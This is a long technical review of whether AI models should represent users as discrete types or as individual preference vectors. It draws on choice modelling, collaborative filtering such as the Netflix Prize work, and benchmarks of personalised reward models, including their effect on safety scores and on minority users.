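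Even a clear result might not settle how to model users, because categories and continua can coexist. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) reviews models that combine the two, including some in which people belong to several categories by degrees, much like soft membership. It also discusses theories in which a characteristic is continuous for some people and categorical for others. For example, some users might gradually want more detail as they learn a subject, while others switch abruptly from wanting an overview to wanting everything. And even if a taxon existed, its members could still differ a great deal, so its existence wouldn't justify giving them all the same answers.

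Most of the evidence also compares people with each other, whereas an assistant has to respond to one person on many occasions. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues, who examined six samples and found that patterns across people often didn't hold within individuals. The variance was up to four times larger within individuals than in groups. Across people, fear and avoidance went together, but for some individuals they were unrelated, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

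The same could happen with tastes in answers. Users who prefer short answers might also tend to prefer technical terms, because experts want both. But a doctor at the end of a night shift may want a shorter, plainer answer than usual. An assistant that had learned the link between brevity and jargon by comparing users would respond to her requests for shorter answers by adding more jargon, whether it had classed her as an expert or given her her own user vector.

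## What choice models and recommender systems show

An assistant mostly needs to predict what people will choose, whereas personality tests record how people describe themselves. Researchers in marketing and transport have modelled choices for decades, and several have directly compared types with continuous scales. Companies that recommend films and products also predict choices, using far more data.

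### Two models of taste

Both kinds of choice model score an option as a weighted sum of its attributes, where each weight reflects how much the person cares about that attribute. A driver choosing between two routes, for example, weighs the cost against the travel time. With two options, the Bradley-Terry formula is usually used to convert the scores into choice probabilities. The models differ in how they assume the weights vary across the population.

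A latent class model assumes a few types of people, with identical weights within each type:

probability of a person's choices = sum over k of π_k × P(choices given β_k)

Here π_k is the share of people who belong to type k, and β_k is that type's list of weights. "Latent" means that nobody observes which type each person belongs to.

A random-coefficient model, also known as a mixed logit, lets everyone have their own weights, which follow a continuous distribution f, usually a bell curve:

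probability of a person's choices = ∫ P(choices given β) × f(β) dβ

The integral, like the sum, averages over all the weights the person might have. McFadden and Train note that a mixed logit is a latent class model when its distribution has only finitely many points, so one formula covers both the discrete and continuous cases.

Either model can then estimate one person's weights. A random-coefficient model typically shrinks the estimate towards the population average. A latent class model calculates the probability that the person belongs to each type, then averages the types' weights using those probabilities. Individual-level comparisons therefore usually test soft membership against user vectors and provide little evidence about hard types.

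### Simulated shoppers

Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity*, simulated supermarket scanner data so that they could check each model's estimates against the households' true tastes. The discrete and continuous models recovered those tastes and predicted new choices about equally well, except that the continuous models did very poorly when each household had made few purchases. The continuous models nevertheless fitted the existing data better.

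Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) cite this study among those suggesting that the practical differences between such models are "at best minor". That is fair for households with many purchases, but not for those with few, which an assistant's new users resemble.

The exception is a little surprising, since shrinkage should keep a continuous model from giving too much weight to a few purchases. But the model has to use the same data to estimate how much households differ, and a wrong estimate makes it shrink by the wrong amount, which may be part of the explanation. *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis* (Goeken, Kurz and Steiner, 2023) reports that Otter and colleagues also found in 2004 that types worked better when each person supplied little data.

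A companion study, *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002), used product ratings instead of purchases. Each simulated data set had 150 consumers, who each rated 18 or 27 versions of a product. In most of the data sets, the consumers formed two or three groups with some variation inside each group, so neither model's assumptions were quite right. The table shows the typical error in the estimated weights for those data sets, where noise made up either 5% or 35% of the variation in ratings.

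| Model | 5% noise | 35% noise |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everybody | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Separate regression for each person | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Random coefficients | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Latent classes | 0.28 | 0.31 |

When the ratings were very noisy, estimating each person separately was no better than treating everybody alike. The two models that pool data, random coefficients (which is continuous) and latent classes, did far better. Random coefficients was slightly more accurate when the ratings were clean, and latent classes was more accurate by a wider margin when they were noisy. Andrews, Ansari and Currim say it isn't clear why noise hurt the continuous model so much. The groups in the data presumably helped the latent-class model. In the few data sets with only one group, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for a continuous model.

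### Why a better fit didn't predict better

Fit measures how well a model reproduces the choices used to estimate it, including patterns that arose by chance. Suppose someone has no preference between two brands and happens to buy brand A three times out of four. A model that estimates a 75% chance of buying A gives that sequence a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.105. A model that estimates 50% gives it only 0.063, so the 75% model fits better. But if the next four purchases split evenly, the 75% model predicts them worse, giving them a probability of 0.035, compared with 0.063 for the 50% model.

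In the companion study's noisy data, separate regressions explained 81% of the variation in ratings. Even someone who knew every consumer's true tastes could have explained only about 65%, so much of the regressions' apparent success came from matching noise.

This can't be the full explanation for random coefficients, which accounted for about 68% of the variation. Andrews, Ansari and Currim saw no sign that the model was fitting noise instead of real differences between people. More likely, two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. Latent classes miss some real differences between members of a type, which reduces their fit and accuracy. Random coefficients capture more of those differences, but chance also affects each person's estimate more.

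The same pattern appears in a newer and larger simulation. Goeken and colleagues created 240 data sets of 600 people, who belonged to two, three or four groups with some variation within each group. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a person's choice.

| Model | Choices used for estimation | New choices |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everybody | 78.7% | 76.5% |
| Latent classes | 90.5% | 83.5% |
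| One bell curve | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Several bell curves | 94.3% | 83.8% |
| Several bell curves, number set automatically | 94.7% | 82.4% |

The four models that allowed for differences between people all clearly beat the one that ignored those differences. Of those four, the model with the best fit was the least accurate on new choices.

Models that predict choices equally well can differ in how accurately they estimate uncertainty. Goeken and colleagues also used each model to calculate a range that should contain a person's true weight 95% of the time. The ranges from the single bell curve contained it 75% of the time, and those from latent classes 1.4% of the time. With hundreds of people in the data, a latent class model can estimate a type's average weights precisely, but it then uses those averages as every member's weights. An assistant built this way could predict well and still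 be badly overconfident about an individual, which would make it ask too few questions.

### Danish drivers

In *A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models*, Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2007) used real survey answers from 1,723 Danish car travellers. Each person repeatedly chose between a slower, cheaper journey and a faster, more expensive one. The researchers grouped the travellers by trip purpose and fitted several models to each of the six groups.

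A model with two values of time fitted best in all six groups, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. For shopping trips, its estimates imply that 79% of travellers valued an hour at about 14 kroner and 21% at about 103. On the adjusted measure, where higher is better, the two-value model scored 0.137, a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) 0.134 and a model with one value for everybody 0.104. Allowing travellers to differ therefore improved the fit much more than choosing two values over a bell curve did.

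Hess and colleagues didn't test the models on new choices, so their result doesn't show that two types would predict better. It also doesn't show that Denmark has two kinds of driver, because two values can summarize a skewed continuum well, just as two bell curves did for users who liked answers of different lengths. The two-value model was also faster to estimate, taking one or two seconds while the bell curve took between 51 and 131, though this mattered more on the computers of 2007.

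Their simulations show that a model that assumes the wrong distribution of tastes can produce false differences between people. In one simulation, each traveller had one of two attitudes to time, and all cared equally about cost. A model that assumed tastes follow a bell curve wrongly showed differences in how much travellers cared about cost, because it couldn't represent the two attitudes to time properly. Discrete models with too few values made the same kind of mistake. When attitudes to time followed a bell curve, the discrete model needed five or six values before the false differences in attitudes to cost largely disappeared. An assistant could similarly conclude that users differ in how much warmth they want when they really differ in some other way that its model represents badly.

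### Types with variation inside them

A mixture of normals combines the two approaches. It assumes several types, but gives each type its own bell curve of weights instead of a single set. With one type, it is an ordinary random-coefficient model, and if the bell curves shrink to points, it becomes a latent class model.

In *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* (2016), Keane and Wasi compare this model with two others on three data sets. They note that two or three bell curves can usually approximate even very complicated distributions of taste.

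The best model depended on the data. In surveys, where people choose between hypothetical products, it was often a single bell curve with an extra factor that scales all of a person's weights up or down. In records of real purchases, such as frozen pizza, a mixture of several bell curves could capture patterns that this model missed. Keane and Wasi therefore warn against using surveys to study how tastes vary in actual markets. Their warning is relevant to assistants because developers often learn about preferences from people paid to compare answers to questions they didn't need answered.

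The extra scaling factor is also hard to interpret. Someone with low weights on everything may not care much about the options, or may care but choose carelessly. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, because both produce the same choice probabilities in the model.

Continuous models fare somewhat better against discrete ones on real choices than in the simulations. Voleti and colleagues compared the models on eleven real data sets, according to Goeken and colleagues. A mixture of bell curves, with the number of curves estimated from the data, predicted new choices best. A single bell curve came second on average, ahead of latent classes. Continuous models therefore seem a reasonable default when each person has made a fair number of choices.

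### Clusters against neighbours

Recommender systems have a simpler task than choice models in one respect, because they don't need to explain why people like something. In *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998) compared several ways to predict a person's tastes from other people's.

Their cluster model assumed a small number of types and learned them with expectation-maximisation, the technique MaxMin-RLHF uses. Their correlation method had no types. To predict your rating of a film, it looks at everybody who has rated it and gives more weight to those whose past ratings rise and fall with yours:

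predicted rating = your average rating + weighted sum of (each person's rating − that person's average)

Each user thus has their own set of neighbours, and the sets overlap. (This helps little with "grey sheep", whose tastes match nobody else's.)

The researchers tested the methods on film ratings from 0 to 5. The table shows the average error in predicting a user's other ratings.

| Ratings known for the user | Clusters | Correlation |
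|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.127 | 1.257 |
| 5 | 1.144 | 1.139 |
| 10 | 1.138 | 1.069 |
| All but one | 1.103 | 0.994 |

With two ratings, clusters clearly outperformed the correlation method, and with five the two were about level. Beyond that, the correlation method kept improving but clusters hardly did, because further ratings add little once the system has identified a user's type.

The cluster model did worse elsewhere. It was the best method in only 2 of 16 comparisons. For television viewing, where the procedure produced just three types, it was roughly as useful as recommending the most popular programmes to everyone. The film test was somewhat unfair, though, because Breese and colleagues saved computing time by training the cluster model on only the 300 most popular films, then tested it on about 1,600.

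### Matrix factorisation

The method that later became dominant gives every user a vector. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and mostly empty cells. Matrix factorisation looks for a few numbers per user and per film that reproduce the known ratings when multiplied together, then uses them to fill in the gaps. Here is a tiny table of ratings from 1 to 5:

| | War film | Romance | Heist film |
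|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gita | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Hugo | 1 | ? | 2 |

Measured from the middle of the scale, Finn's ratings are +2, −2 and +1. One number for each film (2, −2 and 1) and one for each user (1 for Finn, −0.5 for Gita and −1 for Hugo) reproduce all seven known ratings. Gita's rating of the war film, for instance, is 3 + (−0.5 × 2) = 2. The missing ratings follow:

- Gita, heist film: 3 + (−0.5 × 1) = 2.5
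- Hugo, romance: 3 + (−1 × −2) = 5

Nobody told the system what the scale means. It might measure action, or it might measure something that no critic has a word for.

Real systems use more numbers. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, mention 20 to 100 per user and film. Their formula also allows for films that almost everyone likes and for users who rate generously:

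predicted rating = overall average + film's bias + user's bias + sum over k of q_k × p_k

where q_k is the film's position on scale k and p_k is the user's. One way to find the numbers is to hold the films' numbers fixed while calculating the best ones for the users, then do the reverse, and repeat. A penalty on large numbers works as a form of shrinkage.

The Netflix Prize let researchers test such methods on a larger scale than before. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers. It offered $1 million to the first team to reduce its own system's error by 10%. Koren and colleagues cut the error by 8.43% in 2007 and, with another team, by 9.46% in 2008. By 2008 they were blending over 100 sets of predictions, most of them from versions of matrix factorisation. The combined solution that won the main prize included their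 work (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*).

This is strong evidence that user vectors predict tastes well when ratings are plentiful. However, Koren and colleagues compared factorisation with methods that rely on similar users or films, not with clusters. The improvement was also small. The prize required reducing the error from 0.951 stars to 0.856, so even an excellent model of someone's taste is often wrong by almost a star. Much of what it does predict comes from the films' and users' biases rather than individual taste.

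*Recommendation Algorithms* (2026), a comparative study of film recommenders, describes matrix factorisation as the most popular method for learning a model from past ratings.

### How groups survive

A user with no ratings has no row in the table to factorise. *Privacy Preserving Inference of Personalized Content for Out of Matrix Users* (2025) notes that comparing users with one another can't help when someone's preferences are entirely unknown. Clusters learned from behaviour don't help at first either, because the system has no behaviour to use in choosing one. They become useful after the first few ratings, as in the film experiment. Until then, the system needs information from elsewhere or has to start from what most people like.

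A recommender system can use a user's group to help predict their ratings. Koren and colleagues give each attribute, such as an age group or postcode, its own vector, and add those vectors to the user's personal one. If people under 25 average −0.6 on the scale in the example, the system would predict that a new user aged 20 will give the war film 1.8 stars and the romance 4.2. As the user rates films, the system learns a personal vector to add to the group's.

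Other systems learn the groups from the data. *Matrix Factorization with Dynamic Multi-view Clustering for Recommender System* (2025) describes an algorithm that groups users and films while it learns their vectors. The method aims to handle cold starts and sparse ratings and to reduce computation. Like a mixture of normals, this design uses groups to help estimate individuals' preferences, but people in the same group can still get different recommendations.

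### From films to answers

In the film ratings, as in the earlier shrinkage example, individual estimates outperformed types as data accumulated, and the same should hold for assistants. The changeover came at about five ratings, but that number depends on the task, so assistants should not use it as a fixed threshold. Users who rarely rate answers may take a long time to reach the changeover.

The methods transfer less well, because recommenders choose from a fixed list of items. The average film in the Netflix data had about 6,000 ratings, so the system could estimate its position on each scale accurately before recommending it to anyone new. An assistant usually writes a new answer that nobody has rated, so it has to calculate the answer's position from the text. Low-rank reward models do this with their shared scoring functions, which replace the films' numbers in matrix factorisation.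 If those functions give the wrong score for an answer's warmth, even a perfect estimate of how much warmth the user wants won't help.

Choice models have an easier job for a similar reason. Hess and colleagues knew the exact cost and duration of every journey. Nobody can list all the attributes that matter in an answer about a medical worry, let alone measure them.

Assistants also get much less explicit feedback than recommenders. The average Netflix customer in the data had supplied about 200 ratings, while people seldom rate a chatbot's reply. Users do leave other evidence, such as asking for a shorter version or rephrasing the question. Recommenders also learn from indirect signals, including purchases and browsing, but a chatbot's are harder to interpret because someone who stops replying may have found what they needed or given up.

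The ratings users do give are unrepresentative. Breese and colleagues point out that people mostly rate items they chose to try, and they are more likely to try things they expect to like. With an assistant, people may be more likely to rate an answer when it is unusually good or infuriating. A system trained only on those ratings would predict a user's strong reactions better than their everyday preferences.

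## What tests of personalised reward models show

Several studies have given competing reward models the same people's choices between answers, then counted how many further choices each model predicted correctly. This is closer to an assistant's task than predicting film ratings. But researchers have simulated most of the people, and how they do so can largely determine which method performs best.

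### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. The simplest were a single reward model for everybody and a separate one for each user. A version of P-RLHF gave each user a learned vector, and variational preference learning inferred a vector from the user's past choices. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trained a small transformer on many users to predict someone's next choice from a few earlier ones, an approach known as meta-learning. The comparison didn't include a mixture reward model.

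| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% opposed the majority | Match between the majority's choice and each user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets. Separate models came second, and learning from everyone's choices improved accuracy by up to 6% over them. On the Reddit summaries, all the methods did about equally well except one, which showed the language model the user's three most relevant earlier choices. That method's accuracy was close to guessing on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the language model's small size, which is plausible, since such examples helped a 70-billion-parameter model in the SynthesizeMe study.

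Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by as much as 36%. Much of that gap came from how the data was constructed. In P-SOUPS, even a perfect model of the majority would be right only 51–59% of the time for any user, while a perfect individual model could be right every time because the simulated users never contradict themselves.

Real people are less consistent, and Dong and colleagues suggest they would probably repeat no more than 90% of their choices. If so, personalisation could add at most 3 to 9 percentage points for the five Reddit workers, because the majority's choice already matches theirs 81–87% of the time.

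Separate models were also trained on far more data than an assistant could expect to have. PersonalLLM's full training set had about 100,000 choices, while most people in the datasets of real chatbot users made fewer than 30.

### How the data prejudge the question

P-SOUPS defines three either/or preferences, concerning expertise, informativeness and style. These combine into eight possible personas, of which the test used six. The population therefore consists of discrete types, but three scales, each set to −1 or +1, describe the same personas exactly, so success on P-SOUPS is little evidence for either approach.

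PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. Researchers can create more users by blending these models in different proportions, which gives each new user soft membership in several types. A method such as LoRe, which represents every user as a blend of shared scoring functions, matches how these users are built. A method that allows only hard types, assigning each user to just one, fits them only if a single model dominates each blend.

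Sharing data across users can make a reward model less accurate for someone with unusual preferences. The majority's choice matched that of the eighth PersonalLLM user only 33% of the time, and the single reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly. A separate model for this user predicted them well, and P-RLHF, the best method on average, fell between the two.

### New users

Dong and colleagues also tested how well the methods adapted to new PersonalLLM users who had supplied 30, 100 or 300 choices. GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full data. Finding the most similar existing user and using that person's reward model was barely more accurate than no personalisation.

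Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user resembles assigning them to a type with one member. This is a poor version of the type approach because it copies that member's idiosyncrasies, and with so few existing users, even the most similar may not be very similar. A mixture reward model would average over many similar people. The result is evidence against simple matching, but little evidence against types in general.

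GPO's success may not carry over to other populations either. On P-SOUPS it failed to learn individual preferences, and more training data didn't help.

### The cost to safety and reasoning

Personalising a reward model can make it worse at scoring correct and safe answers above others. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, retrained a copy for each user, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a standard test of this ability. Scores fell by up to 20%. The drop was substantial for PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, where personalisation also improved predictions most. Scores hardly changed for the Reddit summaries, where there was little to gain from personalisation.

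An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn to give unsafe answers that nobody asked for. For example, a user who consistently chooses confident, informal answers hasn't asked for bad medical advice, but the retrained model may no longer distinguish between these preferences.

This test covered only separate models for each user, so it doesn't show whether using types or user vectors would do as much damage. A low-rank reward model that keeps its scoring functions fixed and adjusts six weights is less likely to lose what it has already learned, though it could still give safety too little weight. Developers could reduce that risk by adding a safety score that no user's weights can change.

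### Real users of chatbots

The SynthesizeMe study is more informative about real people. Ryan and colleagues selected 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 pairs of answers each, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. They kept only people with at least five pairs, questions that a language model judged suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language models tended to disagree. The results therefore apply to unusually contestable choices.

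The table shows the share of choices that four methods predicted, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. PAL describes each user as a blend of prototypes.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
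| Single reward model, more training data | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

PAL did better on Chatbot Arena, and variational preference learning did better on PRISM. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are almost 6 points either way, so PAL's lead could easily be due to chance. The 4-point gap on PRISM with the larger model is harder to attribute to chance, but one clear win doesn't establish that vectors work better than blends. The single reward model, helped by its extra data, beat all three personalised methods in every column.

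Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, creates a written profile of each user. A language model generates possible reasons for the user's choices and keeps those that help predict other choices. It then condenses them into a persona and adds a few of the user's most informative choices as examples. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The examples alone achieved the same accuracy, while the persona alone lowered accuracy to 53.7%. Personas were more useful with the 8-billion-parameter model.

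The personas also weren't very specific to the participants they described. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched that participant's statement. Personas written by the largest model matched 56% of the time, but they also matched a randomly chosen participant's statement 46–47% of the time.

On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice improved accuracy by about 0.8 points as the number of choices rose from 2 to 15, so an assistant may be able to learn more over hundreds of conversations than these tests show.

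### When individual terms add nothing

A newer study had much more data per person and still found no benefit from personalisation. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights in a low-rank reward model into a shared part and a personal part. Setting every personal part to zero shows how much individual tastes contribute to the predictions.

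One study used 200 participants from Community Alignment, a large international dataset of people's choices between pairs of answers, with a median of 225 pairs each. The starting reward model predicted 64.0% of choices. The personalised model predicted about 67%, but removing its personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal parts did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. Fitting a personal part to five choices from a new user lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own weights also predicted their choices no better than a random other user's weights did. PReF's test with volunteers did not include this comparison.

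Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could detect individual tastes. In a simulated population with opposing tastes, a person's own weights beat another person's by 40 points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method could have detected strong differences, but it may have missed weaker ones, or ones the underlying reward model doesn't represent. Grouping people into types might reveal some weak differences that individual estimates miss, because it pools more data, but the study didn't test this.

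In the simulated population, a single scale could also replace two types, because two groups with opposite tastes can be placed at opposite ends of it. Eldagla and colleagues' model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0% of choices with one scoring function. LoRe, which doesn't allow them, was at chance with one function and reached 88.8% with two.

Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and report that LoRe's developers told them a bug in the data preparation had affected the figures. LoRe's 10-point gain on PRISM is therefore unreliable. On Community Alignment, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, which is worse than the reward model it started from.

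### Questions with known personal needs

Low accuracy on real choices is hard to interpret because nobody knows how predictable those choices are. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,830 real questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and another that deliberately didn't. A model that saw the list picked the answer that met them 98–99% of the time.

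Without the list, the best model had no information about the user, but it still scored between 72% and 76%, depending on the topic. Some personal needs, such as practical steps, are things most people would want, and human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general. Scores in the seventies on this test therefore aren't evidence of personalisation.

Giving the models a user's past questions made most of them less accurate. They did better when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely needs, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working out what in a user's history matters now.

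The table shows the average accuracy across three topics for reward models that Ma and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a profile of the user.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
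| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Vectors look far better than blends with the larger model, but blends do better with the smaller model when profiles are left out. Because the result depends so much on the underlying language model, it is weak evidence about how to represent people. The test also has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods designed to learn from several choices by the same person.

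A reward model's accuracy at predicting choices is also an imperfect guide to how well it improves answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. The model that was least accurate on the benchmark was second best at picking answers that met users' needs.

### What choices can reveal

Some of these problems would remain with unlimited data. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 5 points. A wins 51.4% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.8 points on average. A would win the same share if everybody preferred it by 0.055 points.

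Anonymous choices between the two answers can't distinguish these populations, which illustrates Shirali and colleagues' proof that such choices can't reveal the average reward. (The first population is a case of an example by Aouad and colleagues.)

Knowing the types solves the problem, but it can mean discarding most of the data. If one person of each type judges every pair, the cases where they all agree show which option has the higher average reward. In the example of the three types with different tastes in summaries, all three prefer the long summary to the medium one 6.9% of the time, and all three prefer the medium one 2.5% of the time. The unanimous choices therefore favour long summaries, which have the higher average reward, whereas a simple count of votes narrowly favours medium ones. But more than 90% of the comparisons aren't unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with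 more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly on such choices and is sure to reach the right average has to discard every comparison that isn't unanimous. Training a reward model for each type first avoids having to discard these comparisons.

Developers also need to know what a disagreement means before they personalise anything. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split between two answers can have three quite different causes:

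| Cause of the split | Choose A | Give the same answer when asked again | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Personalisation helps only in the second case. Repeating the question identifies lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain identifies indifference, but it takes both to distinguish all three. In real data the causes are mixed, and the calculation for lasting disagreement is

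lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

The formula gives 0 when all the disagreement is noise and 1 when people are evenly and permanently split. If two people disagree 48% of the time and one person contradicts their own earlier choice 20% of the time, it gives 0.56. It assumes that a person's second answer is independent of their first, which fails if they remember what they chose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

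Lasting disagreement doesn't imply that people fall into discrete types. Suppose half of a population chooses A 75% of the time and the other half chooses it 25% of the time. In another population, people's chances of choosing A are spread evenly between about 7% and 93%. In both populations, people choose A half the time overall and repeat their choice 62.5% of the time when asked twice. Asking each person four times hardly helps, because 21% of the first population and 23% of the second would choose each answer twice. Distinguishing the populations reliably would take well over a thousand people, whose earlier answers would have to have no influence on their later ones.

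Asking users different questions about the same taste is more practical than repeating a question, and more detailed feedback also helps. According to Saravanan and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues found that choices between two answers may not be enough to identify hidden differences in preferences, while choices among three, or rankings, are.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies compares hard types with user vectors on the same real users with equal data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* comes close. It tests variational preference learning, PAL, LoRe, PReF and its own method on PersonalLLM, the Reddit summaries and PRISM, using the same small language model. Its method performed best, but the comparison doesn't include hard types.

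*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* tests types, but on only 21 workers. It sorted them into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three results are close to guessing, so the difference means little.

A better experiment might recruit 1,000 regular users of an assistant and have each compare 150 pairs of answers to their own requests over several weeks. Users could rate two answers as equally good, and they would see some pairs again later. The researchers would keep each person's last 50 choices for testing. Those 50,000 choices would give a margin of error of roughly half a point, compared with almost 6 points for some of the Chatbot Arena results.

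All the models would start from the same reward model and train on the same choices. One would treat all users alike, one would assign each user to a single type, and one would let users belong partly to several types. The other two would give each user a vector, shrunk towards the population average in one model and towards a type in the other. The researchers would choose the number of types and the scoring functions on separate data, then test each model after 0, 3, 10, 30 and 100 choices from a new user. They would also score each person's choices using the type or vector of another person picked at random, to separate the effect of personalisation from general improvement.

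Finally, the participants would rate answers produced with each model without knowing which model was used, and the researchers would run the same safety and reasoning tests on every model. If types did better with three choices and vectors did better with a hundred, an assistant could switch between them. If neither did better than the single model, developers would have little reason to build detailed user models for choosing between answers.

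## Users who fit no type

Accuracy averaged over everybody can hide people whom a system serves badly. Those most at risk are atypical users, whose preferences or needs lie far from the centre of every type and from the population average. A user can be atypical in three ways:

- **An extreme taste.** Someone wants far longer answers than almost anybody else, so no type's centre is close.
- **An unusual combination of ordinary tastes.** Someone wants plenty of technical terms but also long, patient explanations, while most people who like jargon want brevity.
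- **Membership of a small group.** Blind users, for example, share many needs. A type of their own might suit them well, but a system limited to five types may never create it.

Unusual combinations of traits are easy to overlook because each trait may be ordinary on its own. Suppose tastes for jargon and brevity both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. A user at +1 on jargon and −1 on brevity is ordinary on each scale, since about a third of people are at least that far from the average. But only about 1 person in 150 has a combination at least that unusual. A system that predicts this user's taste for brevity from their taste for jargon would estimate +0.8, which is off by 1.8. If it ignored the correlation, it would estimate 0 and be off by only 1.

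### A user at 2.5

In the earlier shrinkage example, liking for long answers has mean 0 and variance 1, each observation adds noise with variance 4, and the system assigns everyone in the upper half of the population to a type centred at 0.80. Iris has an extreme taste, with a true liking of 2.5, which is higher than about 99.4% of people's. The table shows the expected squared error of four estimates of her taste after n observations.

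| Estimate | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper type's mean | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Iris's own average | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Own average, shrunk to the population mean | 4.16 | 1.81 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Own average, shrunk to the type's mean | 2.46 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

However many messages Iris sent, the system would still place her 1.70 too low. More types would reduce this error but not eliminate it. With five equally large types, the top one would be centred at 1.40, and her squared error would stay at 1.21.

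A continuous model does correct itself, but it also underserves Iris at first. Shrinkage to the population mean gives an error of

(2.5 × 4/(n + 4))² + 4n/(n + 4)²

The first term comes from pulling her estimate towards the average, and the second from noise. The system's estimate averages 1.25 after 4 observations, half her true liking, and 2 after 16.

After four observations, shrinkage improves the estimate for the 92% of people within 1.73 of the mean and worsens it for the other 8%. The system can't exempt that 8% because it can't identify them. If a user's first four observations average 2.5, the chance that their true liking is at least 2.5 is only about 4%. Most people with such data are less extreme than their average suggests, because noise raised their observations.

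Shrinking the estimate of Iris toward the type's mean makes it more accurate for the first five observations and less accurate after that. The system assumes that members of a type are fairly alike, so it attributes her distance from the mean to noise for longer. Developers can reduce this problem by assuming a distribution with more extreme users than a bell curve has, so that the pull toward the mean weakens once someone's data are clearly far from it.

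### Small groups in personalised models

The MaxMin-RLHF experiments showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices worse than chance. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that user vectors often don't solve this problem.

In the PersonalLLM dataset, the minority was the 15% of simulated users whose preferences had the least support among the others. In the DSP dataset, each user had one of five types of preference. Two types covered 60% and 25% of users, and the minority was the other three, with 5% each. The table shows how often each model predicted a choice correctly.

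| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, trained further on the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

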